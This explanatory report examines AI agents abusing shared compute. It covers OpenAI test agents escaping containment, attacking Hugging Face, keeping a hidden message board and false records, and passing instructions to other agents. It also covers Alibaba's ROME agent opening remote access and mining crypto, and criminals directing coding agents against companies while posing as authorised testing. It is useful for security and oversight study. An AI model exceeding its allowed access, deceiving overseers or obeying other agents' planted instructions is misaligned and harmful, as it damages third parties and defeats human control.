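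Choosing another weakness inside a test is very different from attacking another company. OpenAI's alerts in June and early July are better evidence of foreseeability, because they showed agents already breaking into shared systems and reaching the internet. The computer-crime act also allows victims to sue, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software. That exclusion might help a developer whose containment failed.

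*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes avoiding these questions by making any company that deploys an AI model liable for the model's actions as if the company had taken them itself. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The post argues that responsibility works best when it falls on the one party most able to prevent the harm, because that party then invests in prevention rather than in paperwork that clears it of blame.

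Under that rule, the agents' written reasoning would be powerful evidence. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But a company that could lose a case because of such a sentence would have a reason to keep fewer records of its agents' reasoning, the same records its monitors read. The rule would also treat careful and careless developers alike after an accident, although careful developers should have fewer accidents to pay for.

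### What terms of use add

A host's terms of service are a contract with its tenants. They let the host close an account without proving a crime, and they usually make the tenant responsible for whatever runs in that account. They are much less useful against a visitor who reaches the machine through the tenant's application. The agents in July had not signed up with Modal, so Modal had no account of theirs to close.

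Breaking a website's terms is not normally a crime in the United States either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the computer-crime act narrowly, as covering people who enter parts of a computer system they are not entitled to enter, but not people who use permitted access for an improper purpose. The following year, a federal appeal court ruled on a dispute between LinkedIn and a company that collected its users' public profiles. It concluded that visiting pages open to everyone is probably not access without authorisation.

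Under that reasoning, sending code to an application that requires no login might be lawful, even for a purpose the tenant did not intend. Taking control of the whole container would be harder to defend. Using another person's exposed token would be harder still, because leaving a token in public does not give strangers permission to use it. A login would have helped legally as well as practically, by making clear where permission ended.

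### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

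Breaking into another company does not by itself fall under any of the act's categories. Most of them require death, injury or a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' hidden message board and false records might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute the size of the risk. The act excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply.

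The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, so a theft of five test datasets may not qualify. The duties also concern models on the European market, and the research model that did most of the hacking was not on sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

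OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both sets of rules. Reports under either set go to public authorities, so the owner of a relay such as urlquery could remain unaware that agents had been using it.

Since 16 September, OpenAI has also voluntarily committed to publishing straightforward cases of misbehaviour within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The cases that matter most to hosts and targets are complex ones involving third parties. Fried and Sabin report that these will generally take longer, and give no deadline for them.

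The first six disclosures describe incidents that might otherwise have stayed private. In one, a model searched GitHub for exposed credentials and tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up the earnings figures it had failed to find. In others, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking. Two of those uploads were made in the previous October and January, so the services' owners waited many months for an explanation.

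### Identifying foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers by collecting and checking details such as name, address and means of payment. The proposal followed a 2021 presidential order that aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines under false names and disappearing before investigators arrived.

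Being free would not by itself have exempted a service, because the proposed definition includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings" that let customers run software of their own choice. GitHub's build servers and Google Colab seem to fit that definition. An online judge that runs one short program at a time is a less obvious case. A service like mybinder.org, which requires no login, could hardly comply without giving up the openness that makes it useful.

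The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, so the proposal was not binding. President Trump then revoked a separate order on AI, which was the basis for another part of the proposal, on foreigners training large models on American machines. The 2021 order did not depend on the AI order.

Identity checks might have hindered PurpleUrchin, whose operators were apparently in South Africa and needed thousands of new accounts. They would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and entered through a Modal tenant's open application. Checking the tenant's identity would not have told Modal who was using the application.

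### Agents that identify themselves

Websites could decide more easily how to treat agents if they could recognise them. Web Bot Auth, a newer scheme, uses digital signatures instead of the easily faked labels that programs attach to their requests. An agent signs its requests with a private key that its operator keeps secret, and websites check the signatures with the matching public key, which the operator publishes.

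OpenAI has used signatures of this kind for ChatGPT's browsing agent since 2025. A site's operators can use them to admit, limit or block the agent, and they know whom to contact if something goes wrong. Wikimedia's staff would have known at once whose agents had edited their pages if those agents had signed their requests.

A signature identifies the operator but not the agent's purpose. More importantly, it helps only when the operator cooperates and the agent uses the connection the operator set up. Someone who runs a downloaded model to commit crimes will not sign anything. Even an agent with a cooperative operator can send unsigned requests, for example by asking a page scanner to open a website.

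A website could respond by blocking all unsigned automated traffic. That would also shut out small web archives, researchers and hobbyists who have not adopted the scheme, and it would give more control to the large companies that check signatures for many websites. An agent using an ordinary browser would still get through if the website mistook its traffic for a person's.

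## What changes when the abuser is an AI agent

Hosts built most of their defences against people who want a lot of processor time and leave when it stops being profitable. The agents of 2026 needed very little processor time and earned nothing from it. The table compares PurpleUrchin, the best-documented group of miners, with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| | PurpleUrchin | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
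|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money | Passing a hacking test |
| What they took from hosts | Processor time | A place on the internet to work from |
| Load | Steady, heavy processor use | Under three recorded actions a minute |
| Services used | Several hosts, mostly for the same job | Many services, each for a different job |
| When something failed | Repeated it with a new account | Tried a different method |
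| When a host closed an account | Had thousands more | Often had no account of their own to close |
| Who can answer for it | Unnamed operators | OpenAI |

### How miners and agents behave

A host can discourage miners by raising their costs. PurpleUrchin earned about two cents per GitHub account, so even a tiny fee would have made mining unprofitable. But an agent working on a task does not stop when the effort exceeds the reward. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work on a hacking task, the more likely the agent was to join the secret message board.

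On the other hand, an agent may leave a host alone if it can get what it needs elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes a note to AI agents that Hugging Face had in September in the file that tells security researchers how to contact the company. The note says the CyberGym test is freely available on GitHub and adds, "Go get your high score there, no need to hack us." This may work even though it reads like a joke, since AISI stopped Mythos 5 in most of its replays with a plain warning. The note might not have worked in July, when the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

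PurpleUrchin's operators spread the same work over several hosts. The agents instead ran programs on one service, stored files on another and sent commands through a third. Each company therefore saw a small part of the operation, and closing one route left the others open.

The agents could read an error message and try something else, while PurpleUrchin's software could only follow the steps its programmers had written. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length by skybrian, describes an intruder that changed channels when blocked and kept returning to earlier leads. The agents were not especially fast at repeating a step, however. At its peak, PurpleUrchin's software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, which is faster than the agents acted on average.

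Shutting out one agent may not keep out later ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's package store and used it to regain administrator control, without needing the earlier agents' accounts. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package collections that agents had used for messages.

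OpenAI can answer for its agents because it is a known company that kept records and admitted responsibility. But for several days in July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model, investigators might have had as much trouble identifying that person as they had identifying PurpleUrchin's operators.

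### How much computing the attack needed

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agents averaged about 2.7 actions a minute over those nearly 108 hours, but their pace varied a good deal. According to the daily figures in noze, they took 1,135 actions on 10 July, or about 0.8 a minute, and 7,677 on 11 July, or about 5.3 a minute.

Suppose each of the 17,613 recovered actions kept one processor fully busy for five seconds. Together they would have used about 24 hours of processor time. A miner using all four processors of a standard GitHub build server throughout the period in which the actions took place would have used about 431 hours, nearly 18 times as much. Hugging Face could not recover every action, so the true number was higher, but even five times as many would have used less than a third of the miner's total.

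The agents needed so little from the host because the models that chose each step ran on OpenAI's computers. The application on Modal only had to carry out the resulting commands. In cryptomining, the calculation is the product, so the host's processors have to do all of it.

A quota on processor time limits how much a visitor can cost the host, but not how much harm the visitor's traffic can do to other people. Similarly, the short delays that Cijitter adds on build servers ruin a miner's earnings, but an agent would only wait a little longer for each result.

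Agents can also cause heavy load. They used OpenAI's package store so much that it failed on 4 July, and research agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US government website in one day. A limit on requests might have slowed those agents, but it would not slow an agent that makes a few well-chosen requests to a company's login page.

### What gave the agents away

Apart from the package store's failure, the signs that revealed the agents in these cases had little to do with load. OpenAI's 27 June alert came from a tool that detected a machine probing others on the network, and its 19 July alert concerned unusual requests involving identities and permissions. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, and Transluce recognised agents on urlquery by what they were looking for.

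At Hugging Face, no single alert was decisive, and the intrusion came to light only when an AI system connected several of them.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls the critical measure "time to conviction", or how long defenders take to become sure they are under attack. Recorded Future has an interest in this argument because it sells information about security threats, but the events at Hugging Face support the argument.

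Hosts of shared public compute have an even harder job, because the attack targets someone else and they, like Modal, may not know what a tenant's application is for.

### The training agent that reportedly mined cryptocurrency

In one reported case, an AI agent itself mined cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained the agent, called ROME, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a good score.

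Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from a research team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent opened a connection that could give an outside machine remote access to the server. The researchers also found that graphics processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency.

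Nobody had asked the agent to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of training an agent to use tools. They created practice tasks with hidden security traps, and safe solutions for the model to learn from. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that they also tightened the restrictions on the model.

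Not everyone accepts this explanation. On the discussion site LessWrong, sfv wondered whether the agent had tried to copy itself to an outside machine, but another commenter replied that it might instead have installed a malicious software package. The second commenter argued that an agent already working on a server gains almost nothing from a connection that lets outsiders in, while an attacker elsewhere would find one very useful. The logs, as the paper describes them, are also consistent with a malicious package, because the agent would have started the installation itself.

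The destination of the coins might show whether the agent or a malicious package started the mining. If they went to a stranger's wallet, a malicious package would be the more likely cause. If the agent set up its own wallet, the logs should contain traces of that. The paper's account of the incident doesn't identify a wallet, coin or amount. OpenAI's agents had a reason for their attack, but mining didn't help ROME with its tasks, so a malicious package remains a serious possibility.

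The mining ran on servers the team was already using for training, so it was not freejacking. It is still relevant to hosts because a firewall detected it from network traffic. High processor use would have been a poor sign of mining on machines that should be busy all day.

### Whether agents bring anything new

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques used in the Hugging Face attack mundane, although it considers the agents' autonomy new. It argues that AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks but not how they fundamentally work. Hugging Face agrees that a capable person could have found and used the same weaknesses, which included passwords that stayed valid for too long and accounts with more access than they needed.

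The tests at other companies support this view. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that the models that reached real systems over the summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The application on Modal required no password.

The agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment is less familiar. They found several flaws in the package store that its maker had not known about. Skilled people find such flaws too, but these agents found them during a test that was supposed to keep them contained.

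The SANS article also points out that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, but that evidence is now out of date. By August, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once, although over many attempts. On 1 December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency was responding to news that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

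Hugging Face thinks the number of attempts matters more than the individual techniques, writing in its timeline that "volume is what changes the defensive problem". Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, but they tried enough of them to find a route through several separate systems. The failures also hid that route, because defenders had to pick it out from thousands of minor events while the agents kept trying new actions.

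A computer can easily carry out 163 actions an hour, but that is far more than one person can investigate. If each action took an analyst five minutes, keeping up would require about 14 analysts on duty at all times. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack for this reason. Defenders may not always be able to do the same. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

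OpenAI accepts parts of both views. Its report says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that limited permissions and strong logins matter as much as before. But it also tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that attackers have limited attention. It recommends several independent defences, because agents may find a flaw in any one of them.

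Hosts can still prevent much of the abuse with old precautions such as a login. The bigger change comes after a precaution fails, because AI agents can make hundreds of attempts in a day to exploit a mistake that a human intruder might have overlooked for months.

### Agents that pass on instructions

People designed how PurpleUrchin's programs divided up their work, but OpenAI's agents worked out their own arrangement. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents formed teams with others that had the same task, and that they used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator.

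The habit seems to have begun by accident. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared storage as reminders to themselves or to test whether the storage worked. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not the only ones using the storage. On 12 May, one agent that could not get a file it needed left a message asking any other agent to "upload if found!"

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the same behaviour could spread much further. In a passage that Willison quotes, he compares it to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. His "two halves of a worm" are a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes, but instructions left in the shared package store changed what other agents did. Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents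 could carry such messages between people's personal agents.

The July records partly support Green's argument. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents were taking the same test, and many had impossible tasks, so the messages offered help with what they were already trying to do. An agent that books someone's dental appointments has no similar reason to follow a stranger's message, so the message would have to override the owner's instructions.

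The AISI agents that shared a message board on GitHub were also taking hacking tests, and Wikimedia saw no sign that the notes agents left on its servers led to coordination. The elements Green describes therefore exist, but no message spread among agents working for unrelated people in any of these cases.

A host can't rule out agents passing instructions to each other by improving isolation, because public projects and datasets exist so that strangers can read what others have written. It could remove messages it recognises as instructions to agents, but it would have to leave ordinary documentation alone, and much of that is now written for agents too.

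### Criminals with agents

Developers and testers were running the agents in most cases so far. Criminals also use agents, but the best evidence is that they run them on servers rather than free computing services.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by OALABS (also known as OpenAnalysis), describes one such case. An attacker broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it as a staging base. The owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. The files included records of more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

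The attacker broke into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest, including which weaknesses to look for and how to exploit them. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the attacker presented the work as an authorised security test. Codex had a smaller part and refused some requests.

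The attacker still supplied the targets and goals, so these agents were much less independent than those that attacked Hugging Face. The attacker probably wanted money, since they asked about the market for stolen access, but TechRadar reports that the researchers found no sign that the attacker had sold anything or blackmailed the companies.

A larger operation followed much the same pattern. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server with over 13,000 files, from which someone used Claude Code to help collect passwords and tokens. The operation had recorded more than 900 successful break-ins.

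The closest known case to the abuse of shared public compute occurred on 10 May 2026, when Sysdig watched an attacker's AI agent start from a notebook left open to the internet and copy an internal database in under an hour. The attacker routed some of the agent's requests through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs, so that they came from 11 different addresses. The service has free and paid plans, so the attacker may or may not have paid for the relay.

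The NCSC has a broader view because organisations report attacks to it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software designed for security testers, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

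Running an AI model takes a lot of computing that somebody has to pay for, so illegally resold access has something in common with freejacking. A criminal who wants to run agents cheaply may therefore have more reason to steal access to a model than to open accounts on build servers. The agent itself needs only a small machine, which is cheap to rent, though a free service might still appeal for its trusted internet address.

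Researchers are also more likely to find some criminals than others. Cisco Talos studied AI chat logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the study found hackers of all skill levels using AI, mostly commercial models. Careful attackers and those who run models privately are less likely to appear in logs exposed this way.

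The OALABS logs survived because the agents ran on a server that its owner could examine afterwards. A free build server or notebook normally disappears when the job or session ends, along with any records the agent kept there. The host may still have its own logs of accounts and connections, but these rarely show whether a person, a script or an agent chose each step. There is no public count of criminals who direct agents through free services, and the known cases are too few to support an estimate.
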